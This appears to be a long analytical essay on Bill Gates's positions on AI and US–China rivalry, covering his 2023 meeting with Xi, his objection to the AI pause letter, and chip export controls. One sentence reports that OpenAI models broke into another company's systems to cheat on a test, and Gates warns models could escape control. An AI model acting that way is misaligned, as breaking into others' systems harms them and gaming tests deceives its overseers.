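# Bill Gates on AI and US–China relations

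## Gates's ties to China and the June 2023 meeting with Xi Jinping

Bill Gates co-founded Microsoft and now heads one of the world's largest charitable foundations. Since 2023 he has argued publicly about what rivalry between the United States and China means for the control of artificial intelligence (AI). That spring he opposed a letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, that called for a six-month halt to training the most powerful AI systems. He argued, among other things, that China would not stop. By August 2026, according to Reuters' *Bill Gates, alarmed by AI, has policy ideas he wants to discuss* (2026), he wanted the two governments to restrict dangerous models and hoped to propose this to China's president, Xi Jinping, in person. He had met Xi in June 2023, when they reportedly also discussed AI.

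Gates deals with China through both Microsoft and the Gates Foundation. He gave up his full-time job at Microsoft in 2008 and his board seat in 2020, according to The Standard's *Gates primed for Xi reunion after China aid pledge*, though he still advises the company occasionally. Shin (2023), in *Xi Jinping calls Bill Gates an 'old friend'*, described him as Microsoft's largest shareholder, which is almost certainly wrong because the big index-fund managers own far more of it. Still, his fortune comes from Microsoft, so he is not neutral about its prospects in China.

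The foundation has worked with Chinese partners for more than 15 years, mostly on health and agriculture. Its best-known venture there is the Global Health Drug Discovery Institute in Beijing, a non-profit it set up in 2016 with the city government and Tsinghua University to look for new drugs against diseases such as tuberculosis and malaria. According to the Beijing Municipal Government (2024), Beijing's mayor, Yin Yong, credited the institute with a series of breakthroughs in using AI to develop drugs.

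In the debate Gates joined, a frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so a model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine how it responds. They can then run the model, change it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips, chip-making tools and related computing services to China. The US government introduced the first sweeping set in October 2022, reasoning that training a frontier model takes so many of these chips that a country unable to buy them will fall behind.

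### US–China relations in early 2023

Reuters' *China's Xi tells Bill Gates he welcomes US AI tech in China* described relations between the two countries in mid-2023 as at their lowest point in decades, with AI one of the main points of friction. The United States had export controls in place, and China had cracked down on consultancies and banned some sales by the American chipmaker Micron. Earlier in the year, a dispute over an alleged Chinese spy balloon had led US Secretary of State Antony Blinken to postpone a visit to Beijing, and talks between senior officials had stalled.

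Gates thought the hostility between the US and China was a mistake. In January 2023 he told the Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, that China's rise was a "huge win for the world" (Mollman, 2023, *Bill Gates says the rise of China is good for everyone*). He pointed out that China had been poorer than India in 1980. He complained of a "lose-lose mentality" on both sides. He feared that American politicians, if asked whether they would like the Chinese economy to shrink or grow by 20%, would vote to shrink it, without understanding that a poorer China would also do less to cure cancer or solve climate change. He warned that American hawkishness could become self-fulfilling.

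Gates also criticized the Chinese government in the same appearance. He said that China was "not a democracy" and was an outlier in staying so autocratic at its level of wealth. He also said that it should have vaccinated its elderly against COVID-19 much faster, and that the world would never know the true number of deaths. But he thought the United States was politically weaker than it had been, in a world system built around American leadership, and concluded that China and India needed a larger role in world governance.

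The economic half of this argument works best for goods that everybody shares, such as a cancer drug discovered in Shanghai that helps patients in Ohio. It applies less clearly to a technology with military uses, where one country's gain may well be the other's loss. The remark is good evidence that Gates favoured engagement with China before he said much about AI and China together, but it does not amount to a view on AI, which was not among the examples that Mollman reported.

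### The meeting at Diaoyutai

Gates landed in Beijing on Wednesday 14 June 2023, on his first visit to China since 2019. On Thursday he toured the drug institute, gave a speech there and met Mayor Yin. The same day the Gates Foundation (2023) announced that it would give the institute $50 million over five years and that the Beijing city government would match the sum. Tsinghua was to contribute in kind, with research platforms, training and help in turning discoveries into treatments.

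On Friday 16 June, Xi received Gates at the Diaoyutai state guest house, where Chinese leaders traditionally host senior foreign visitors. Xi called him "an old friend" and the first American friend he had met in Beijing that year. Reuters' *Xi Jinping meets Bill Gates in China, calls him 'an old friend'* (2023) described it as Xi's first meeting with a foreign entrepreneur in years. Tim Cook of Apple, Elon Musk of Tesla and Jamie Dimon of the bank JPMorgan Chase had all visited China in the preceding months, but most of the chief executives who came that year met no one more senior than government ministers.

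Shin called the meeting one-on-one, but China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, and its foreign minister, Qin Gang, sat in. Their presence suggests that China's interest in the meeting went beyond philanthropy. Blinken's postponed visit was due to begin two days later, and Bloomberg's *'You are the first American friend I've met in Beijing this year'* (2023) noted that the meeting raised expectations that Xi would receive Blinken too. AP (2023) observed that the Communist Party was also trying to revive foreign investors' interest in a slowing economy. Gates was presumably a convenient guest for both purposes because he was famous, friendly and not a government official.

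Xi told Gates in June 2023 that they had not seen each other for "more than three years", but the gap between their reported meetings was nearly eight years. Reuters put their last reported meeting in 2015, at the Boao Forum, an annual conference on the island of Hainan. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Xi Jinping Meets with Co-chair of Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation* (2015) dates that meeting to 28 March 2015. On 23 September of that year, Gates also helped to welcome Xi to Microsoft's headquarters, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Xi Jinping Visits Headquarters of Microsoft Corporation of the US* (2015). Neowin's *Chinese President Xi Jinping visits Microsoft's Redmond campus* reported that Gates and his wife met Xi there in private.

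"More than three years" would fit November 2019 much better. Gates met Xi's wife, Peng Liyuan, in Beijing on the 21st of that month, according to *Peng Liyuan Meets with Bill Gates* (2019), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He was also on the guest list for the New Economy Forum, a business conference in the city (Bloomberg New Economy, 2019). Xi received the forum's foreign representatives on the 22nd, according to China Daily's *China to continue opening-up process despite obstacles, says Xi* (2019). Gates may have been among them, though no known record shows that he attended. Xi may instead have been speaking loosely about the pandemic years, which is roughly how AP interpreted the remark. If the two did meet in 2019, the public list of their contacts is incomplete, which is a reason to be careful about anything else missing from the official accounts.

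### What each side reported

The Chinese government published a readout, or official summary of the meeting, the same evening. *Xi Jinping Meets with Co-chair of the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023) consists mostly of Xi's remarks. He praised the foundation's work, listed his own diplomatic initiatives and promised that China would never seek hegemony. He also offered "extensive cooperation" with other countries on scientific and technological innovation, and named climate change, pandemic response and public health as challenges to work on. The readout does not mention AI, and innovation is the closest topic it covers.

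The readout paraphrases Gates's side of the conversation in one paragraph. According to the ministry, he praised China's record on poverty and its COVID response, which had "set a good example for the world", and promised more cooperation on medicines, public health and farming. The COVID remark seems inconsistent with what he had said in Sydney five months before. He may have been polite to his host, or an official may have tidied up his words. The ministry is the only source for the remark. In his own texts that week, Gates praised China's progress on poverty and malaria but left out its handling of the pandemic. The readout is therefore good evidence of what Beijing wanted to publicise, but weaker evidence of what Gates said.

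Gates's exact words at the meeting come from a state television recording of the opening pleasantries, which AFP's *Xi Jinping meets with 'old friend' Bill Gates in Beijing* (2023) quoted. He said he was honoured to be there, had been disappointed not to come for four years, and expected to cover many important topics, which he did not list on camera.

In his blog post *I'm visiting the country after four years away*, Gates (2023) wrote that he and Xi had discussed global health and development challenges, "like health inequity and climate change", and what China could do about them. The rest of the post is about the drug institute, a national seed bank he had toured, and rice varieties for African farmers. The post does not mention AI, but the word "like" leaves room for other subjects, and a short travel post may not cover everything they discussed.

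The day before he met Xi, Gates (2023) spoke publicly about AI in one sentence of *Remarks at the Global Health Drug Discovery Institute*, predicting that technologies including AI would bring rapid breakthroughs in health care and education. This is the only statement about AI in the two texts he published from Beijing. It is entirely hopeful and does not mention dangerous systems or rules that the two countries might share.

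Reuters is the only source for the claim that Xi and Gates talked about AI. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks told the agency that Xi discussed the global rise of AI and welcomed American firms, including Microsoft, bringing their AI technology to China. One of them said Xi also discussed Microsoft's business development in the country. Reuters noted that these comments did not appear in Chinese state media or in Gates's post.

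When Reuters published an early version of the story, *China's Xi tells Bill Gates he welcomes U.S. AI tech in China*, the foundation had not yet responded. By the fuller version, the foundation had only directed Reuters to the post, neither confirming nor denying the story. Microsoft and the Chinese government's press office had not responded by then. Other outlets repeated the story, sometimes in Reuters' own sentences, but did not independently confirm it.

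Xi probably raised AI at the meeting, since two sources gave matching accounts and the foundation did not deny them when it had the chance. Both sources described Xi's remarks, but no published text records Gates's reply. He may have discussed the risks at length, or said little and changed the subject.

The reported remarks are also about commerce. Microsoft had been in China for more than 30 years and had a large research centre there, and Bing was the only foreign search engine accessible from behind the country's internet firewall. Microsoft was also the main backer of OpenAI, whose chatbot ChatGPT had set off the AI boom but did not let users in mainland China sign on. In other areas Microsoft was retreating. It had replaced its networking site LinkedIn in China with a basic jobs app in 2021, and in May 2023 it announced that it would close the app too. Given this background and the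 American export controls in force, an invitation to bring AI technology to China is a bid for investment and access. It does not imply any view on whether AI is dangerous or on how two rival governments might restrain it.

Gates could not have accepted it anyway, because he had left Microsoft's board three years earlier and was travelling as co-chair of the foundation. Xi may have hoped he would pass the message on. If the second source is right about Microsoft's business plans, Gates's two roles were less separate at the meeting than the official accounts imply. Still, calling the meeting an early round of the AI diplomacy he proposed three years later would be an exaggeration.

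### Criticism of the visit

The sharpest criticism at the time came from the Free Beacon, a conservative American news site. *Bill Gates Meets China's Xi After $50M Donation to CCP University* presented the pledge as a gift to a university under Communist Party control that does research for the Chinese military. Citing the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a defence think tank, the site wrote that Tsinghua trains students for China's nuclear weapons programme, holds credentials for classified military research and has allegedly carried out cyberattacks for the state. It also objected that Gates's philanthropy had sent millions of dollars to Chinese government agencies. An earlier Free Beacon article, *Bill Gates Unveils $50 Million Partnership With Chinese University*, noted that a committee of the US House of Representatives had just backed a ban on public funding for laboratories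 in China, which would not apply to a private foundation.

The headline names the wrong recipient. According to the foundation's announcement, the $50 million goes to the drug institute, a separate non-profit to which Tsinghua contributes as a partner. But the institute and the university are linked. The institute's director is a Tsinghua professor, and in the foundation's press release a vice-president of the university looked forward to the renewed support benefiting its academic disciplines and the training of its scientists. So the university does gain from the arrangement. The critics did not show any path from research on malaria and tuberculosis drugs to weapons or cyberattacks. The Free Beacon did note that drug discovery involves studying potent viruses, but so does much ordinary medical research.

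Its article on the meeting included no reply from the foundation, which also did not answer Shin's request for comment on the trip. The foundation generally justifies working in Beijing by arguing that poorer countries bear 90% of the world's burden of infectious disease, while only 10% of spending on drug research goes to the diseases that affect them most. The Gates Foundation's *Advancing global health innovation, equity, and accessibility* adds that pooling public and private resources brings affordable Chinese medicines and health products to people who need them. This is a decent argument for the institute, but it does not answer the complaint about Tsinghua's military work, and the foundation did not write it to do so.

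The Gates Foundation cannot run projects in China without the authorities' consent, which gives Gates a reason to stay on good terms with them. For his views on AI, this matters more than the concerns the Free Beacon raised. When he met Premier Li Qiang in New York in September 2025, he promised that he and the foundation would work for closer communication between China and the United States, according to the Chinese government (2025). There is no sign that dependence on the authorities' consent has dictated his opinions, and he probably would not have called China an autocratic outlier in front of a Sydney audience if he had been guarding his words. But he was speaking outside China then, and the texts he published from Beijing in June 2023 do not criticize the Chinese government.

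## Why Gates opposed a pause on AI development

### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute published its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, on 22 March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,000 people signed in the first week or so, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the count later passed 31,000.

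The request was narrower than many headlines implied, because it allowed AI research in general to continue and companies to keep selling existing systems. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit compliance. Governments would meanwhile set up regulators and start tracking large pools of computing power.

The letter also called for the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. A halt by American companies alone would not have met those terms. But the letter names no country and does not explain how Chinese laboratories would come to join or how anyone would check on them. It is also unclear whether the signatories wanted American laboratories to pause if the others refused.

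### The objections of April and May 2023

Gates first commented publicly on 3 April, when he told Rigby, in *Bill Gates says calls to pause AI won't 'solve challenges'*, "I don't think asking one particular group to pause solves the challenges." He did not understand who the signatories thought could stop, whether every country would agree to stop, or "why to stop". A month later he went further, arguing on the American network ABC that you probably hurt yourself if you "pause the good guys and you don't pause everyone else" (Bove, 2023, *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk's call to pause new A.I. research*).

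Gates's complaint about who would stop had some force, because "more powerful than GPT-4" does not define which systems are covered. Pringle (2023), in *'It won't solve the challenges'*, pointed out that nobody knew whether the AI projects at Tesla, Musk's own company, would count. Within days of publishing the letter, the Future of Life Institute responded in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) by proposing a limit on the total computation used in a training run, which most researchers accept as a rough measure of a model's power. Very few organisations could reach such a limit, so few would have to stop.

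A short list also weakens his question about "every country in the world". The letter required the key actors to take part, and most countries had no laboratory that could train a model beyond GPT-4, so the question is mainly about China.

Gates did not name China in the remarks that Rigby and Bove reported. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had recently left Google, made the China argument explicitly. He told CNN in early May that he had not signed because "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't", and that it was "very hard to verify whether people are doing it". Bove quoted those lines at the end of the article about Gates, so they are easy to misattribute to him. Gates came closest to the point about verification when he said, in Rigby's paraphrase, that the details of any pause would be complicated to enforce. Still, "everyone else" plainly includes rival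 states, so the China argument is a fair reading of Gates's position.

He also mentioned "huge benefits" and said the task was to identify "the tricky areas". He did not say that a pause would delay the benefits, but it would delay at least those that need a model stronger than GPT-4. The day before the letter appeared, he had published an essay on how AI could reduce some of the world's worst inequities. Six months is a short delay for problems of that scale, and nobody was proposing to withdraw GPT-4 from the clinics and classrooms he had in mind.

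Gates also worried that bad actors might use AI to drive cyberattacks if they got ahead, and he wanted the "good guys" to have strong AI first. When asked whether he could guarantee that they would, he replied, "If you stop the good guys you can guarantee it won't happen."

This argument treats criminals and rival states as one group, though a pause would affect them very differently. Criminals could not train a frontier model in 2023. They used what others had built, so a pause on frontier development would have delayed their tools along with everyone else's. A rival state could train its own models and might well gain ground during a pause, but then the worry about bad actors is the same as the worry about China.

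### Would China have continued?

Whether China would have continued depends on what its leaders wanted and on what they could see of American behaviour. In the table below, the United States and China each choose whether to stop or continue. Each pair of numbers shows how the two countries rank the result, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with the American score first. The numbers are illustrative.

| What the two countries do | Scores if each gains by racing alone | Scores if both prefer a joint stop |
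|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| US stops, China continues | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| US continues, China stops | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Both continue | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Suppose first that each country gains by racing alone. If the United States stops, China scores 4 by continuing and 3 by stopping. If the United States continues, China scores 2 by continuing and 1 by stopping. So China continues either way, and an American pause lowers the American score from 2 to 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In this case, Gates is right that the side that pauses hurts itself.

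Even then, both countries would prefer 3 points each to 2 each. The argument rules out only a pause that is one-sided or unenforced. If the two governments could detect cheating and penalize it by more than one point, neither country would gain by continuing development.

Now suppose both countries prefer to stop together, perhaps because they fear losing control of the technology more than they want to lead in it. If the United States stops, China scores 4 by stopping and 3 by continuing, so it stops too. The claim that China would continue is then false, provided China can tell that the United States has stopped.

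A country that cannot tell whether the other will stop has to guess. If *p* is the probability that the other stops, stopping is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average and continuing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so stopping is better only when *p* is above one half. Below that, both countries race, and each can cite the other's racing as proof that it was right. Hinton's remark about verification therefore matters more than his remark about China, because without verification the race can continue even if both governments want it to end.

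Bove's article gives mixed evidence about which set of scores fitted China in 2023. A 2021 report from Georgetown University estimated that China spent at least $1.6 billion a year on military AI, which suggests that its leaders saw an advantage in racing. But the Pentagon had just asked Congress for $1.8 billion in new AI investment, so by that measure the United States looked no keener to stop. Bove also noted that China was ahead of the United States in regulating AI, which shows that its government was willing to restrain its companies, though not necessarily to give up ground to a rival.

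### The replies of the letter's authors

Staff at the Future of Life Institute argued that nobody "wins" by building powerful systems that may be uncontrollable, which implies that the United States and China should both prefer a joint stop. That may be true, but a government acts on its beliefs about the risk, and the institute had no evidence about what Beijing believed.

Its other reply was that six months is too short for anyone to catch up. This is a better argument because it means a country loses less if it stops and the other doesn't. If both countries prefer a joint stop, and stopping alone leaves the United States with a payoff of 1.8 instead of 1, that is only slightly worse than when both continue. The United States should then stop if it thinks there is at least a one-in-six chance that China will too, whereas before it needed even odds. But if each country does better by continuing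 when the other stops, both will still continue, even though stopping alone does less harm.

However, the same document concedes that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Anyone who took the letter's aims seriously would therefore have wanted to extend the pause beyond six months, which would have given rivals the time to catch up that the institute said they would not have. Gates could reasonably have made this argument, but in the interviews he mostly questioned whether a pause could get started.

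The institute argued that a pause could be verified by tracking computing power. The chips for a very large training run sit in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Chips and power supplies are easier to count than lines of code, so inspectors could in principle look for runs above an agreed size. Hinton was more pessimistic. He favoured global rules modelled on the nuclear treaties, but thought that rivals could develop AI in secret much more easily than weapons of mass destruction.

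Both have a point. Inspectors who find a large data centre still need to know what it is computing, and a government could split a training run across several sites or rent capacity abroad. Better training methods also let developers get the same ability from less computation, so a fixed limit on computation becomes less useful every year. A large, deliberate breach over six months would probably have been hard to hide completely, but no inspection system existed in March 2023, and nobody was going to negotiate one in time for a pause meant to start immediately. The verification argument therefore succeeds as an objection to that pause, but it is much weaker as an objection to ever trying one.

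The institute also cited the precedent of recombinant DNA. Biologists halted some experiments in the 1970s and drew up safety rules at the Asilomar conference in 1975, after which the field made huge progress. This is a useful example of scientists stopping voluntarily, but they did not face a military rivalry or a commercial race on anything like the scale of those over AI.

Gates's critics had another reason to discount his view, since Microsoft had invested a further $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023, as Pringle reported, and a pause would have directly affected OpenAI's next model. That is a fair reason for caution about Gates, but Hinton reached much the same conclusion without such a stake.

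### What he thought of a slowdown by 2026

Gates supported rules for AI, but in 2023 he did not accept that anyone had a good reason to slow its development. In the March 2023 essay he wrote that the world needed "rules of the road" for AI, and on ABC he complained that American regulators were not keeping up. That July he compared AI with the car, which governments had regulated rather than banned (Pringle, 2023, *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons*).

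By August 2026 he did accept it. In *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, Gates (2026) argued that the world was unprepared for what was coming. Fortune (2026) reported that he had always wished innovation would go faster but now thought people needed time to prepare. He also warned that as models become more powerful, they could act against human interests and escape control. A month earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on a test. Fortune observed that Gates cited no specific example of the technology's advances, so it is hard to know how much that incident influenced him.

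Gates wrote that he would probably support "a credible plan for slowing down AI advances globally", according to Axios, but he did not expect one. He thought the geopolitical and economic incentives were "pushing too hard to go full speed ahead", according to the longer extract in Slashdot's *Bill Gates Proposes Major Limits On AI Development*.

This is close to what the pause letter called for in 2023. The letter wanted a pause that was verifiable and included all the key actors, and a credible global plan would presumably have to meet the same conditions. So by 2026 Gates largely agreed with the letter that this would be good, and disagreed mainly about whether it could happen.

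Gates's pessimism may itself make a pause slightly less likely. If both countries prefer a joint stop, each will stop only if it thinks the other probably will, and a famous American saying publicly that nobody will slow down makes the other's cooperation a little harder to believe in. His warning in Sydney that hawkishness can be self-fulfilling could also apply to his own forecast about AI.

The commercial pressure he described had also become less one-sided by the autumn. According to *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation* (2026), a Reuters story published by KELO-AM, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had all called for slowing the development of increasingly capable systems. The Future of Life Institute had guessed in 2023 that the laboratories would privately like a pause but felt unable to take one alone. These statements partly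 support that guess, though a chief executive risks little by calling for a slowdown that depends on everybody else.

Gates did not think AI companies could arrange a pause among themselves. According to the Russian state agency Sputnik, he told *The Economist* in December that an agreement among developers would not be enough to slow them down, and that some enthusiasts for faster AI would call it collusion. He thought governments had to be involved and had to act together. He had made a similar objection in April 2023, when he said that asking one group to pause would not solve the problem.

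### "China will win" as a reason not to regulate

In autumn 2026 Gates attacked an argument that sounds a lot like his own earlier one. President Donald Trump had dismissed warnings about existential risk as a hoax that threatened American innovation and helped China. In an interview broadcast on NBC's *Meet the Press* on 27 September, Gates replied that all countries should want safeguards. To anyone who claims that "China won't put these safeguards in place", he said, "I totally disagree with that" (Bloomberg, *Bill Gates Says Trump Is Wrong to Hold Out Against AI Safeguards*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

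A blunter version circulated in China. On 1 October, the financial site Sina Finance (新浪财经) posted a video titled *微软创始人比尔·盖茨：AI监管不会拖慢发展，别拿 “中国会赢” 挡枪* (2026), which translates roughly as "AI regulation won't slow development, so don't use 'China will win' as a shield". The site did not name an interview. The video probably refers to the NBC broadcast four days earlier, since the substance matches, but the phrase "China will win" may be the headline writer's and not Gates's.

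Gates gave two reasons. He expected China to support AI safety because it does not want to be attacked either, and he thought safeguards would not put the United States at a disadvantage in its race with other nations. The first reason is a prediction, and his August essay contains some weak evidence for it. There, Gates credited China with going furthest in protecting children who use AI, citing its restrictions on companion apps that can make minors emotionally dependent. The evidence is weak because a government can protect children from chatbots without giving up any military or commercial advantage, whereas China might have to give up both to limit its most capable models.

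The claim about disadvantage depends on which safeguards he means. Testing a model before release might delay a company by a few weeks, which a country with a reasonable lead can absorb. Stricter rules would cause longer delays. The claim is also in some tension with what he wrote in August. Safeguards that barely slow AI down provide little of the extra time that he thinks society needs. Slowing it enough to provide that time brings back the worry about China, and he then has to rely on his expectation that China will adopt similar rules.

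In terms of the table, Gates seems to think that each country gains by racing alone when the issue is a slowdown, but that both prefer to act together on basic safeguards, so his positions need not contradict each other. This view is plausible, because a country that skips safety tests while its rival carries them out gains little and may be the first to suffer if something goes wrong.

### The letter to Congress

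On 4 December 2026 Gates published an open letter asking the incoming Congress to make AI its highest priority. He wrote that he had always wanted technology to advance as fast as possible, but "With AI, my feelings are different" (Fried, 2026, *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority*). He wanted companies to share safety evaluations with the government before releasing their most advanced models. He also asked for a restriction on releasing sufficiently powerful models in forms that let users remove the safeguards, and for regulators with the power to enforce it.

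*Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people* (Stan, 2026) lists seven steps, none of which is a pause. Two days before the letter appeared, Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, had demanded an immediate pause for advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks. Gates instead asked Congress to speed up the use of AI in public services and to control which of the strongest models companies may release. His rules would not limit how quickly a company could train its next model.

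Gates still thinks, as he did in 2023, that a voluntary pause by one group would fail and that rival powers are unlikely to slow down together. He no longer asks "why to stop", since he now thinks that slowing down would be desirable if someone could arrange it. In 2023 he treated the danger of bad actors as a reason for the "good guys" to keep building. Chen (2026) reports in *Bill Gates says it's 'completely irresponsible' for AI to not have safeguards* that on NBC he still considered people who misuse AI the more immediate danger, but he now treated that as a reason for the government to require safeguards.

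## Gates on chips, open research and who leads

### The case for openness in 2019

Gates doubted that either country could own AI. At a Stanford symposium in March 2019, he called the question of whether China was ahead "ill-defined", according to Shine's *US, China have no boundary on AI development*. He described the field as "global AI", pointing out that Microsoft and Google both had laboratories in Beijing and that some of the world's best AI work was going on across the street from Tsinghua University.

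That November, Gates told a New York audience that trying to stop Beijing from developing innovative technologies was "beyond realistic" (Zhou, 2019, *Bill Gates: Paranoia on China is a 'crazy approach' to innovation*). American politicians were then treating Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company that now also designs AI chips, as a security threat. Gates suggested testing such claims objectively.

Two weeks later, at the New Economy Forum in Beijing, he said that "AI is very hard to put back in the bottle" and that "whoever has an open system will get massively ahead", according to Bloomberg's *Bill Gates Says Open Research Beats Erecting Borders in AI* (2019). His reason was that an open system can combine insights from more sources. He said almost every paper from Microsoft's laboratory in Cambridge would have Chinese, European and American names on it.

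Gates used "open" to mean that researchers and papers cross borders, not that models have open weights. His remark would look wrong as a forecast about models, because the most capable ones available in late 2026 are closed. It has held up better as a claim about research. Chinese laboratories have stayed close to the frontier despite years of American restrictions, though some of what they learned apparently came from closed American models.

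Gates also had a personal grievance against American investment restrictions, which had stopped him from building an experimental nuclear reactor in China. At the same forum, he called this "a five-year setback for technology" (Fortune, 2019). This complicates his wider argument, because if American rules can set a reactor back by five years, they can presumably slow other technologies too, as supporters of chip controls hope.

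### What he said about chip bans in 2025

Gates discussed chips in an interview with CNN's Fareed Zakaria, recorded on Friday 9 May 2025 for broadcast that Sunday. CNN's own article about the interview, Duffy's *Bill Gates warns Elon Musk's DOGE cuts will cause 'millions of deaths'*, covers aid cuts and tariffs but not chips. Benzinga's *Bill Gates Slams Trump's Tariffs* has the fullest quotations on chips. Gates said American bans had "forced the Chinese" to go "full speed ahead" on chip manufacturing, and that they were "making great progress". He added that people everywhere would have access to AI and could adapt it as they liked.

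Some of the coverage went further than these quotations. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN headlined its report *Bill Gates: U.S. tech bans on China are backfiring*, and Benzinga wrote that neither country was likely to come out on top. Both are paraphrases. A ban that speeds up Chinese chipmaking has a drawback, but it backfires only if that drawback outweighs whatever the ban achieves, and Gates is not quoted as saying that it does.

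In the same interview, Gates named "Can the U.S. stay in the lead?" as one of his concerns, according to *Bill Gates says businesses need to understand the politics* (Pringle, 2025). He also did not want other countries to fear that the United States would suddenly withdraw its technology.

### From the ban to Chinese chips

The claim about chips is a causal chain in which each link could fail separately: the United States bans sales, Chinese companies lose their supply, the state and the companies invest in replacements, the replacements become good and plentiful, and Chinese laboratories use them to train competitive models.

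The ban has been patchy. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), says the controls have expanded "in fits and starts" since October 2022. In the month of Gates's interview, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce a worldwide licensing scheme inherited from President Biden. It later licensed exports of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, to China but still barred the newer Blackwell line.

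Chinese companies therefore never lost their whole supply. They could rent American chips in other countries' data centres, and some may have obtained banned ones. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot, the Beijing startup behind the Kimi models, of acquiring servers with Blackwell chips and using others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026, a Next Web story republished by ChinaTechNews). Nvidia's boss disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*).

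It is harder to tell how much of China's investment the ban caused, because Beijing had already made chips a priority in its Made in China 2025 plan, seven years before the first sweeping controls. Beijing also discourages purchases that Washington would allow. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by the American research firm Rhodium Group, describes a Chinese government trying to forgo American chips in order to build up its own. The bans probably sped up an existing policy by guaranteeing Chinese chipmakers customers who could not buy better chips elsewhere.

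Those chipmakers have moved quickly. In September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of its Ascend 960 chip by nine months (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). Its chairman Eric Xu said that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). Deng expected Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon to dominate the Chinese market for AI servers (*Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, 2026). Some analysts expect domestic chips to supply 90% of the country's demand (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*).

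But market share is a poor measure of output. If Nvidia cannot sell its best chips in China, Huawei can take most of the market while Chinese laboratories have far fewer chips than they want. This seems to be roughly what has happened, since Huawei admitted in September that its supply could not keep up with demand.

The quality of Huawei's chips is also a problem. Discussing an earlier Huawei roadmap in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the analyst Chris McGuire judged that the company had probably stalled at the 7-nanometre generation of manufacturing. Newer generations fit more transistors into the same area, which is one of the main ways American designers improve their chips. Huawei has to improve its chips in other ways, and its best one at the time was two older processors packaged together.

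Gates was therefore right about China's effort and "great progress", but China still does not have enough computing power. Rhodium Group estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms under two American policies. The looser policy would let Chinese firms rent American chips through American cloud companies. The stricter one would police rentals and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences.

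| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls leave China further behind in every column. Gates could reply that which column applies depends on the policy, because strict controls make quick growth more likely. Even if strict controls always led to quick growth and loose ones to slow growth, the American advantage in 2030 would be five times under both policies, and the advantage in 2027 would still be larger under strict controls.

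So controls can speed up Chinese self-reliance and still slow the training of Chinese frontier models for several years. These are projections, and a good model depends on more than computing power. The comparison also stops in 2030. After that, a China with a large chip industry would be much harder to hold back than one that still depended on American suppliers. Gates's objection is therefore more convincing about the 2030s than about the effects of the controls so far.

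### How far behind Chinese models are

In September 2026 Gates told Yicai (第一财经), a Chinese business news outlet, that by various measures China and the United States each had four or more organisations with state-of-the-art models. He said all of these models were better than the best model of about four months earlier. He called this "hyper-competition" (超级竞争) and said it benefited users such as African governments, who could choose among many good, cheap models.

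Measurements from the autumn are roughly consistent with his view. In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?", Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI (October 2026) found a longer gap in cybersecurity, of six to seven months, in "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber". The longer figure may matter more for safety rules, because cybersecurity is one of the areas where Gates fears AI most.

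Neither figure confirms that four Chinese organisations are within four months of the frontier, because both concern the best open-weight models, not the fourth-best Chinese laboratory. They also leave out unreleased models.

The gap is short, but Chinese chips do not seem to be the reason. Yu (2026) reported in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, attracted attention for approaching the best American systems with comparatively little computing power. Moonshot rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*. The best-documented case of a competitive Chinese model therefore depended at least partly on foreign data centres, and it lacks the last step in Gates's argument, in which Chinese chips narrow the gap.

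Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, which means training its own model on Fable's answers. If he is right, the small gap between Chinese and American models depends partly on Chinese laboratories having better American models to learn from. A laboratory can stay within a few months of a rival by distilling its models, but it would need other methods to overtake it.

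Restrictions on chips may also have pushed Chinese developers to use computing power more efficiently. In November the Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times its size. If the claim holds up, restrictions on chips cannot easily stop this kind of progress.

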